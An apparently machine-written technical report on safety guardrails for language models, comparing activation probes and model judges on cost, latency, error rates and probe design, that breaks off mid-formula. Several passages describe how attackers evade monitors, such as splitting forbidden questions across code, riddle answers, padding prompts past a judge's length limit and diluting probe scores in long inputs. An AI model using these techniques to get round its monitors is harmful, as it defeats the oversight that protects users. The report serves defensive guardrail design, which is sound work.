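# Activation probes and language-model judges as safety guardrails: cost, latency and the evidence needed to replace one with the other

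## What guardrails, judges and probes are

A guardrail is a check on a language model's inputs or outputs that runs in deployment and can block, stop or escalate an exchange (a user's input and the model's response to it). The protected model is the deployed model whose traffic the guardrail checks. Developers add guardrails because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer dangerous requests it was trained to refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for monitoring requests to Google's Gemini models instead of relying on the model to reject them.

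This report compares two kinds of guardrail, judges and probes. A judge is a second language model that reads the text of an exchange and returns a safety verdict. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers the protected model has already computed while processing the same text.

### From prompt to answer

A harmless request can look like an attack on the surface. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a user asking an assistant how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a common piece of web software.

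The server first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors, drawing on the tokens that came before. The vectors a model computes at each layer for each token are its activations, and one trip through the whole stack is a forward pass. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model uses Llama 2-13B, an open model from 2023, as the worked example in its chapter *All About Transformer Inference*. That model has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so each token produces about 200,000 numbers, counting one vector per layer.

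A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass and stores part of the result for each token in a memory called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process those tokens again. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, running a full forward pass for each. Prefill largely determines how long the user waits for the first word, and decode determines how fast the rest appears.

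The two phases also use the hardware differently. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that a chip does arithmetic and fetches data from memory at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the speed. Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic, because hundreds or thousands of tokens share each fetch of the model's weights. Decode is often limited by memory, because the chip must fetch the weights again to produce one more token for each user. Reading a token therefore takes less time than writing one, which matters for any judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

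How To Scale Your Model calculates a theoretical minimum of about 5 milliseconds per token for Llama 2-13B with one user on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. A 500-token answer would then take at least 2.5 seconds. Assistants make this wait less noticeable by streaming the answer, showing each piece as soon as it is generated. A guardrail that has to see the answer must either check it as fast as it streams or delay showing it to the user.

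### Where a check can sit

The earliest a guardrail can act is before the model answers. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes two ways to run a check on the input. By default, the check starts alongside the model, which keeps the delay low, but the model may have used tokens or called a tool before the check raises an alarm. In the other mode, the model waits until the check has finished, so the developer pays nothing to run the model on a blocked request, but all other users wait a little longer. A probe doesn't fit either mode exactly, because it needs activations that exist only once the protected model has read the prompt. It therefore can't avoid the prefill computation, though it can give a verdict before the first word of the answer appears.

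A check can also run during generation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Anthropic in which one fine-tuned model screens the input and another scores the output at every token, estimating whether the full answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once the score passes a set threshold. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a guardrail that labels each token as it appears, and a variant that assesses only finished answers. According to its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI also checks answers during generation, using "activation classifiers" that monitor the model on sensitive topics and can stop an unsafe answer midway.

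Once a user has read streamed text, nobody can take it back. The opening lines of an answer about Equifax may be the same whether a history lesson or a working exploit follows. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, an implementation error also let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output, and one apparently successful jailbreak turned out to depend on that error.

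The third place for a check is after the model has written the answer but before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, which documents a separate guardrails library, describes this as the default because no unsafe text reaches the screen, but the user must wait for the whole answer and then for the check. One compromise is to check the answer in parts. In the default mode that AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes for Amazon's Bedrock service, the guardrail holds back one or more chunks of the answer, scans them and releases them, which splits the delay into shorter waits.

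Finally, a check can run later, on a log. This is too late to prevent the answer, but the check can take longer and look across many conversations. OpenAI reports using automated systems to search for unsafe patterns that would not be visible at any single moment. The AI Evals FAQ's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* reserves the word "guardrail" for checks in the direct path between user and model, and calls later checks evaluators. On the definition used here, a log check counts as a guardrail if it can escalate a case to a person or a stronger system, but not if it only feeds a dashboard.

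A check's position also determines how much of the exchange it can read, and attackers exploit what it misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes users who split a forbidden question across the functions of a program so that the input looked harmless, and others who had the model answer in riddles that made no sense without the question. The paper's solution was a judge that reads the input and answer together. Paid attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against that judge, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system, which checked inputs and outputs separately. Two weaknesses are too few to estimate the size of the improvement, and the two systems protected different models, but the result is consistent with the idea that reading both parts together catches attacks that separate checks miss.

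### Judges, guard models and probes

A judge can be a general-purpose model with suitable instructions. For example, Kramár and colleagues append the user's text to a fixed detection prompt, send both to a Gemini model and take the decision from its reply. A guard model is a judge that developers have fine-tuned for safety classification by training it further on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text.

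Guard models in this sense date from 2023, when Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta published *Llama Guard*. They found that existing tools for moderating online content were a poor fit because they enforced one fixed policy, ran on small models and did not separate the risk in a user's request from the risk in the reply. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on most of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's side or the assistant's. Its first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and if the verdict is "unsafe", it then lists the categories at issue. Because the verdict is one token, its probability can serve as a graded score.

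OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) describes a later judge that reasons from whatever written policy the developer supplies. OpenAI acknowledges that this reasoning can take considerable time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

Probes have a longer and more academic history. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied what each layer of a neural network contributes. They attached a simple linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and measured how well it could name the object in the picture from that layer's activations alone. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. They compared the probes to thermometers because each takes a reading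 at one spot without influencing the network, which is trained separately from the probes.

A safety probe works like any other probe, but it is trained to predict whether an exchange is harmful. Its developers run labelled exchanges through the protected model, collect the activations, and train the classifier to predict the labels from them. The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector, or about 5,000 for a model the size of Llama 2-13B, compared with seven billion in Llama Guard.

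*Activation Monitoring* (2024) proposed using such probes to monitor deployed language models. It claimed that they are roughly as accurate as text classifiers and that the two make different mistakes, and later work has taken up both claims. By 2026, companies were using probes in products. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes part of the improvement in GPT-5.6's defences against cyber misuse to its activation classifiers.

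### Thresholds, error rates and rare harm

Most guardrails produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A prompted judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. A streaming check produces a score at every token. In its comparison of such checks, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if the alarm goes off even once, so a longer answer gives a check more chances to be wrong.

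Two rates describe a guardrail's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A guardrail that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful case above every harmless one has an AUROC of 1.

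The FPR matters most in real traffic because most exchanges are harmless. For example, if 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful and a guardrail has a TPR of 90%, a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones, and the guardrail catches 90 of them. The other 999,900 exchanges are harmless, so even a small FPR produces many false alarms.

| FPR | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
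|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

If p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR). Improving the TPR barely raises this share. If a guardrail caught all 100 harmful exchanges at an FPR of 0.1%, ten out of eleven of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the FPR to 0.01% instead would make nearly half the alarms correct.

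Developers set their thresholds accordingly. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their early exchange judge to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. At that rate, someone who sends 50 ordinary messages a day would be wrongly refused about once every three weeks. Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They give less weight to false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as the Equifax question. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of short, harmless security questions. An FPR therefore depends on which harmless cases it is measured on, and a guardrail that raises few false alarms on general chat may still raise many for security professionals.

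AUROC can mislead here because it covers every threshold, including many that no deployer could tolerate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes and judges on a related task, recognising high-stakes conversations. Their probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on AUROC but lost to it on TPR at an FPR of 1%. At that FPR, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best judge caught 55%. The judges were open models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the gap may well have changed. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the judges could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A much higher FPR is acceptable where an alarm only triggers a closer look.

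Probes are attractive because they are cheaper to run than judges. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a judge as capable as the protected model could double the cost of serving that model, whereas a probe adds only a small calculation to work the model already does. Any loss in accuracy is much harder to observe than the saving. False alarms produce complaints, but harmful exchanges that slip through usually go unreported, and the hundred harmful exchanges in that million are not labelled. A company that is considering keeping only the probe therefore needs a way to find out what it would lose by switching off the judge.

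## What it costs to run a second model as a judge

How much a company saves by switching off a judge depends heavily on how it runs the judge. In *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of safety guardrails, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran the same eight-billion-parameter guard model in two set-ups, and one cost thirty times as much per prompt as the other. Any estimate of what a probe would save therefore has to start with what the company pays to run its judge.

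### The steps of a judge call

A call to a judge usually begins with a wait, because the request joins a queue until the judge's hardware is free. The judge then reads its instructions and the exchange in one prefill pass, writes a verdict, sometimes after a passage of reasoning, and returns it to the software that blocks or releases the answer. Leaving out the time spent on the network, the delay is:

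delay = queue time + prefill time + (tokens written × time per token)

The computation follows a simpler rule. For each token it reads or writes, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter:

computation ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP). The rule leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which becomes significant in very long texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

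A judge with 8 billion parameters needs 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 operations, or 32 trillion (32 TFLOP), to read 2,000 tokens. A protected model with 70 billion parameters uses 280 TFLOP on the same tokens, so the judge adds about 11% to the compute. A judge with 70 billion parameters would add 100%, which matches the doubling Kramár and colleagues estimated for a judge as capable as the protected model.

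The 11% figure holds only if all 2,000 tokens belong to the conversation. A judge also has to process its instructions, and a detailed safety policy can easily be longer than the conversation it applies to. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are instructions, the protected model has processed only 500 tokens, using 70 TFLOP, and the judge uses 46% as much compute.

Computation is a poor guide to delay, because a model takes much longer to write a token than to read one. Suppose the judge runs on a chip that sustains 400 TFLOP per second and fetches 2 terabytes per second from memory. Reading 2,000 tokens takes 80 milliseconds. The same pass produces the first output token, so a one-token verdict is ready after 80 milliseconds. Each further token requires fetching the model's weights again, which takes 8 milliseconds because they occupy 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the judge writes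 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, computation rises by 10%, but the delay rises to about 1.7 seconds.

Measurements show a similar gap between judges that reason before giving a verdict and judges that don't. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a judge that writes one argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then weighs the two. In a test of 500 prompts on a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, it took 0.664 seconds per prompt, while a judge that didn't reason took 0.067 seconds. The paper also cites a smaller slowdown from Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), whose judge took 170.7% longer with unrestricted reasoning and 34.9% longer with reasoning limited to one sentence.

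A judge the same size as the protected model can occupy hardware for less time than the protected model does, because it only reads the answer that the protected model had to write. If the judge has short instructions and gives a one-word verdict, running both models will probably cost less than twice as much as running the protected model alone.

### Queues, memory and idle hardware

Queue time rises steeply as the judge gets busier. In a simple queueing model with one server, randomly timed requests and calls of varying length, the average wait is the average call time multiplied by ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the server is busy. If the average call takes 0.19 seconds, a request waits another 0.19 seconds on average when the server is busy half the time, and 1.7 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time. A company that wants fast verdicts therefore has to rent more capacity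 than it uses.

When traffic is light, an operator can pay far more for a GPU's idle time than for the time it spends checking prompts. Waibl and colleagues assumed a rental price of $2.39 an hour for an H100, or about $1,720 for a 30-day month. The guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 0.19 seconds to check each of their test prompts, so one chip running continuously could check about 450,000 a day, at roughly 13 cents per thousand. At 10,000 prompts a day, the same rent would come to $5.74 per thousand.

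The judge also needs memory. In *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, Li and Xue (2026) found that each of two eight-billion-parameter guard models added 14 to 16 gigabytes, about what the weights alone should take up. A company can avoid renting a second chip by running the judge on the protected model's hardware, but then the two models have to share its memory. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guardrails for models that compute on encrypted text, running Llama Guard alongside the protected model added almost no memory for encrypted data but reduced the number of requests the hardware could handle at a time from sixteen to eight.

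### Measured overheads and delays

The judges that Sharma and colleagues built for Anthropic added 23.7% to the cost of inference (running the model for its users). The input and output judges were both fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by Anthropic's standards. They note that fine-tuning can reduce computation, because a model specialised for one task can do it with less. They also designed the output judge to store its intermediate results, so it processes each token of the answer only once.

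A judge that checks an answer repeatedly as it is generated processes far fewer tokens if it stores the results of its earlier computation. Suppose the instructions and user's prompt total 1,000 tokens, the answer is another 1,000, and the judge checks it every 50 tokens. The judge processes 30,500 tokens in total if it starts from the beginning each time, but 2,000 if it reuses stored results.

The judge that Cunningham and colleagues introduced to read input and output together cost about 50% more than the older pair of judges. It also caches its earlier work. They attribute the extra cost to using a model as large as Haiku to score the answer, whereas the old output judge was smaller. Increasing the earlier 23.7% overhead by half would give roughly 36%, though the actual figure depends on which model the judge protects.

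Li and Xue compared two ways of checking an answer with a guard model. They used 1,000 exchanges from BeaverTails, a public dataset with human safety labels, and a protected model with eight billion parameters. A guard model that read the finished answer added 450 to 600 milliseconds. A streaming guard model, which ran on a second chip and checked the answer as it was generated, added 40 to 54 milliseconds. The guard models used 1.3 to 8.0 TFLOP per request. By the formula above, that corresponds to only about 80 to 500 tokens, so longer exchanges would need more compute.

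Waibl and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 33 guardrails from 17 developers. They gave each system the same data, one request at a time, and recorded detection, false alarms, delay and price. They ran most of the guard models on an H100 they rented, and called the general-purpose models over the internet at the providers' list prices. The table gives results for some of the judges on 1,400 prompts, 1,100 plainly harmful and 300 plainly harmless. The costs per million are converted from the cost of one pass over the data.

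| Judge | TPR | FPR | Seconds per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (guard model) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $129, or $4 in large batches |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B (guard model) | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.19 | $129, or $0.80 in large batches |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (guard model, online service) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $50 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $64 |
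| Ministral 3B (general-purpose) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general-purpose) | 92.1% | 0.9% | 1.42 | $390 |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $490 |

On these prompts, the best guard models caught as many harmful requests as the best general-purpose models, and the specialised systems as a group were about five times faster at the median. Part of that speed advantage arises because the measured delays include network time for models called over the internet but not for those run on the rented chip. Among systems called over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times faster.

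Specialised guardrails are not consistently cheaper. gpt-oss-120b costs half as much as Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B when the guard model handles one prompt at a time, but about fifteen times as much when it processes large batches. Waibl and colleagues' earlier abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, which covered 28 systems, described specialised guardrails as 5 to 10 times faster and about 10 times cheaper. The full paper puts the speed advantage at the bottom of that range and concludes that cost depends more on how a system is served than on its type.

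Qwen3Guard's TPR of 94.9% counts its middle label, "controversial", as an alarm. Counting that label as safe would reduce the TPR to 82.3%. The FPRs are based on only 300 harmless prompts, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. That is too imprecise for a company that wants to refuse at most one harmless exchange in a thousand. Some judges also failed to give a usable verdict on some prompts. gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model than gpt-oss-120b from the same family, returned none for about a fifth of them, and the published rates exclude those cases. A deployed system would have to block those prompts or let them through.

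On jailbreaks, the expensive judges did better. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of attacks with an FPR of 15.9%, at about $1 per thousand prompts and 1.25 seconds each. All five specialised detectors had an FPR above 25% on harmless requests written in the style of an attack. These detectors were products built to detect jailbreaks or prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Waibl and colleagues didn't run guard models such as Qwen3Guard on the jailbreak data, so the result doesn't show that a fine-tuned judge would fail there. The general-purpose models date from 2025 and early 2026, and several of their developers have since released newer ones. In this benchmark, newer or larger models from the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not reliably catch more attacks.

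The same model's delay can also vary widely between studies. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 0.13 to 0.19 seconds in Waibl and colleagues' tests and about half a second in Li and Xue's. Text length may be one reason. PIGuard, one of the specialised detectors, took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on five of the benchmark's datasets and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contains long jailbreak prompts collected from the internet.

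Averages also hide slow calls. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a simple classifier, much smaller than any judge, that works on a numerical summary of the prompt. Its median delay was 41 milliseconds, but its 99th percentile, the delay that one call in a hundred exceeds, was 326 milliseconds. The test used only 100 prompts, so the 99th percentile rests on one or two calls. Slow calls matter most for agents, which may call a model dozens of times to finish a task. If an agent waits for 50 checks and slow calls occur independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one will exceed the 99th percentile.

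### Making a judge cheaper

The obvious way to cut the cost is to use a smaller model. In the table, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 2.2 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than the 8-billion version. The loss was larger for prompts about self-harm, where the TPR fell from 91% to 80%. The smaller model was no faster when it handled these short prompts one at a time, which suggests that fixed overheads took up most of the 0.19 seconds. It was about five times cheaper only when large batches kept the hardware busy.

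Batching saves money because each fetch of the model's weights then serves many requests. Waibl and colleagues reran ten guard models with up to 512 prompts at a time, and the cost fell by a median factor of 26. They used a cheaper chip for the second run, which accounts for a factor of about 1.6. Batching also adds delay, because each request waits for the whole batch to finish. At Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's batched speed of about 10 milliseconds per prompt, a batch of 512 takes roughly five seconds. A judge that has to answer before the user sees anything can use only small batches, and only if enough requests arrive at nearly the same time.

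A judge can also write less. *Protect* (2025) describes a guardrail that writes its label before its explanation. The system blocks or releases the exchange as soon as the label is complete, then logs the explanation for auditors. Users don't have to wait for the explanation, but it can't improve the label because it comes afterwards. Before dropping reasoning altogether, a company should measure how many verdicts change without it.

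Shorter instructions take less time to process, and their effect on accuracy varies by model. Waibl and colleagues tested one minimal and two longer sets of instructions on four general-purpose models. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of the prompts correctly with the minimal instructions and 89.8% when the instructions also listed the categories of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5% when the list was included.

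If a judge does need long instructions, the server doesn't have to process them again for each exchange. Because they are the same in every call, it can compute their part of the KV cache once and reuse it. This technique, called prompt caching, cuts the judge's computation from 32 TFLOP to about 8 in the earlier example with 1,500 tokens of instructions and a 500-token exchange. The verdict stays essentially the same, because the model works from the same intermediate results. The cache takes up memory, however, and the saving disappears if the instructions change from one customer to the next or if the exchange comes before them in the prompt. Waibl and colleagues did not turn on explicit caching for the models they called over the internet, so a company with a long policy might pay less than their method suggests.

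*Persona Guardrail* (2026) combines several of these measures in a production system. Its judge is a mixture-of-experts model with a few billion active parameters, stores its numbers at reduced precision and writes a single token, "allow" or "block". A serving system built for this workload cut the delay by about 30% compared with a general-purpose one. The judge met its target of answering nine out of ten calls in under 100 milliseconds, not counting the network. It accepts at most 4,096 tokens, and the 2.1% of production prompts that exceeded this limit were rejected before they reached it. If users see those rejections as refusals, the limit adds many more refusals than Sharma and colleagues' judges, which added 0.38 percentage points. If the system instead lets long prompts through unchecked, attackers can avoid the judge by padding theirs.

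Running the judge alongside the protected model hides its delay without reducing its cost. In *HE-Guardrail*'s tests, a guard model on a second chip added nothing to the time until the complete answer was ready, because checking took less time than writing 200 tokens. If the judge reads the answer as it is written, it has to decide from partial text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that guard models trained on finished answers do worse on unfinished ones. Their own monitor, trained on labels for individual tokens as well as whole answers, came close to the accuracy of a full check after reading an average of 18% of an answer. A company that wants decisions this early therefore needs a judge trained to assess partial answers.

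A company can also run the judge on only some of its traffic. Running a judge with a TPR of 90% on a random tenth of exchanges costs about a tenth as much as checking them all, and catches 9% of the harmful ones. That is too few to rely on for stopping a single dangerous answer, but sampling works better for finding persistent attackers. Someone who sends 50 harmful requests has a 99% chance of being caught at least once if the judge's errors are independent. They may not be independent if the attacker has found a wording that the judge reliably misses. A cascade uses a cheaper check, instead of random sampling, to select the exchanges the judge reviews.

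Checking logs can save the most money, if the company can accept a verdict that comes too late to stop the answer. The judge can then use large batches and run when hardware is cheap.

Comparisons between probes and judges often use an expensive judge as the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system, which uses a probe as its first stage, cost 40 times less than their original judge. But they also found that moving that judge to a newer model and improving the software around it made it three times cheaper without a probe, so the final system cost about 13 times less than the improved judge. The reduction in delay also depends on which judge is replaced. Replacing Li and Xue's half-second check is a much bigger improvement for users than replacing a judge that answers in under 100 milliseconds. Compared with running Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on one prompt at a time, even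 a probe that cost nothing to run would save only $129 per million prompts. If the checks can wait for large batches, the saving falls to about $4 per million, which may not cover the cost of building the probe.

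## How a probe turns activations into a verdict

Most of the probes discussed here take each token's activations from one or more layers of the protected model, turn them into a score, combine the scores of all the tokens into one number, and raise an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. Some average all the tokens' activations first and then score the average. Developers choose the layers, the scoring formula and the combining rule, and training sets the weights.

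### Choosing layers

Developers usually find a good layer by training the same simple probe on each layer and comparing the results. When McKenzie and colleagues did this for Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31. Kramár and colleagues simply took the layer halfway through the model.

Li and Xue found that performance rose more sharply in their eight-billion-parameter model, between layers 18 and 21, and then levelled off. They compared layers on the same test data they used for their reported results, which are therefore probably slightly optimistic. An automated search later selected layer 21 too, but it covered only layers 20, 21 and 22.

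A probe can also read every layer at once. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector per token. For a model the size of Llama 2-13B, that would give a simple probe about 200,000 weights instead of the 5,000 it would need for one layer. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which paid attackers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

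### Scoring each token

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the activation vector of token j, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score is:

score(j) = w · x(j) + b

A positive score counts towards "harmful" and a negative one towards "harmless". The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 that developers can treat as a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5.

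A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the activations for "kill" are not affected by "Python process", so a probe may give "kill" a high score and the later words a low one.

A linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence, so it can't easily represent a signal that matters only in combination with another. A small neural network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), can. It first computes a set of intermediate values, replaces the negative ones with zero (an operation called ReLU), and then takes a weighted sum:

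score(j) = v · ReLU(W x(j) + c) + b

Here W is a table of weights, c is a list of constants and v is a second list of weights. In Li and Xue's tests, switching from a linear probe to an MLP with 1,024 intermediate values raised F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.892 to 0.941. The difference was larger for harmful text with disguised spelling or wording.

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) built an option between the two. They started with a linear probe that scores the average of all the tokens' activations, then added terms for products of two or more of the averaged numbers. They trained the terms in order, keeping the earlier ones fixed, so a deployer can stop after the linear part when its answer is clear and compute the rest only for doubtful prompts. The extra terms improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe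 on some categories of harmful prompt.

How developers train a probe can matter as much as its formula. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 on a set of public classification tasks. Logistic regression, which is also a linear probe but is trained differently, reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. A linear probe's poor result in a comparison may therefore reflect its training rather than its formula.

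### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean. This works when the whole text bears on the question, but a short harmful passage in a long text barely changes the mean. Taking the maximum prevents harmless text from diluting a high score, but a single odd token can then trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm.

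McKenzie and colleagues found both kinds of error in prompts they wrote by hand. Their probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

Several rules average over a short stretch of text and then take the highest average. The exponential moving average (EMA) updates a running value at each token:

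EMA(j) = α × score(j) + (1 − α) × EMA(j − 1)

Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each new token counts for half of the running value, and used the highest running value. The maximum of rolling means instead averages every run of, say, 10 or 40 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. It has two lists of weights, a query q and a value v. The value gives each token a score, as in a linear probe, and the query determines how heavily that score counts:

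combined score = Σ e^(q · y(j)) × (v · y(j)) ÷ Σ e^(q · y(j))

Both sums run over all tokens. In McKenzie and colleagues' version, y(j) is the activation vector itself, while Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through an MLP. They also use several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up the results. They show that the probe can process each new token without going back over the whole text if it stores two numbers per head, the current weighted average and the logarithm of the total weight.

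A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose ordinary tokens score −2 and the threshold is 0. The first text has 20 tokens, including four consecutive harmful ones that score 3 each. The second has 2,000 tokens, including the same harmful passage. The third is harmless, but one of its 20 tokens scores 4. In this example, the attention probe gives 20 times as much weight to the harmful tokens and the third text's high-scoring token as to the others.

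| Combining rule | 20 tokens, 4 harmful | 2,000 tokens, 4 harmful | 20 tokens, 1 odd but harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.0 | −1.99 | −1.7 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest EMA (α = 0.5) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Highest mean of 4 consecutive tokens | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Attention | 2.2 | −1.8 | 1.1 |

The mean misses both harmful texts. The maximum catches both but also flags the harmless text, and raising the threshold doesn't help because the odd token scores higher than the harmful passage. The EMA also flags the harmless text at a threshold of 0, but a threshold of 2 would separate the harmful texts from the harmless one. The rolling mean classifies all three correctly, partly because its window happens to be as long as the harmful passage. The attention probe catches the harmful passage in the short text but misses it in the long one, where 1,996 ordinary tokens together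 outweigh the four harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues designed two rules for long texts. The first, MultiMax, keeps the heads of an attention probe but replaces each head's weighted average with its highest single score, then adds these scores, which can come from different tokens. With two heads, a harmful passage that scores 3 on both totals 6, while an odd token that scores 4 on one and −2 on the other totals only 2. This protection against odd tokens depends on the heads having learned to respond to different things. The second rule computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so distant text can't dilute the result.

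The researchers trained most of their probes on prompts of under 10,000 tokens and tested them on prompts close to a million tokens long, made by surrounding a request with program code. The linear probe that used the mean missed 99% of the long attacks. The ordinary attention probe missed 88% and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. Its problem was therefore missed attacks, although the paper's text describes attention probes as prone to false alarms on long inputs. With an EMA instead of the mean, the linear probe missed only 2% of the attacks but flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. The probe with ten-token attention windows missed 3% and flagged 1.2%.

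MultiMax probes missed fewer than 2% of the long attacks, but their false positive rate on long prompts ranged from 2% to 82%, depending on their training and number of heads. One likely reason is that Kramár and colleagues set every threshold on short prompts. The highest score in a text tends to rise with its length, so a threshold that suits short prompts can be much too low for long ones.

The best rule also depends on what the probe has to detect. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean and two weighted averages worked best for recognising high-stakes conversations, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Using only the last token's score worked consistently badly, even though that token's activations can draw on everything before it. Li and Xue, who were looking for unsafe passages in answers, got the best results from the maximum score. The mean of the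 three highest scores came within 0.005 of it on F1 and was less sensitive to isolated spikes. The 90th percentile failed on long answers, where an unsafe passage can make up less than a tenth of the text.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design probes. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its measured performance. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 designs, the best of which used rules similar to MultiMax. The final design did about as well in the team's tests as the hand-designed probe with ten-token windows.

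### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

A probe that checks an answer as the model writes it has to give a verdict at every token, but its training labels usually apply to whole exchanges. For example, two answers about the Equifax breach can start identically but have different labels, "harmful" if the answer goes on to give a working exploit and "harmless" if it only recounts the history.

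If training applies those labels to every token, the shared opening is labelled harmless in one exchange and harmful in the other. The usual training objective, binary cross-entropy, penalises a probe more the less probability it assigns to the correct label. The probe therefore minimises its penalty on the opening by predicting a 50% chance of harm, even though nothing in the opening is harmful.

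Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this. First, they averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens during training, so a single token with a very high score has less influence. Second, they weighted the penalty at each position by how harmful the text looks to the probe at that point. If z(t) is the averaged score at token t, the weight and the total penalty are:

weight(t) = e^(z(t) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ e^(z(u) ÷ τ)

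penalty = Σ weight(t) × cross-entropy(label, sigmoid(z(t)))

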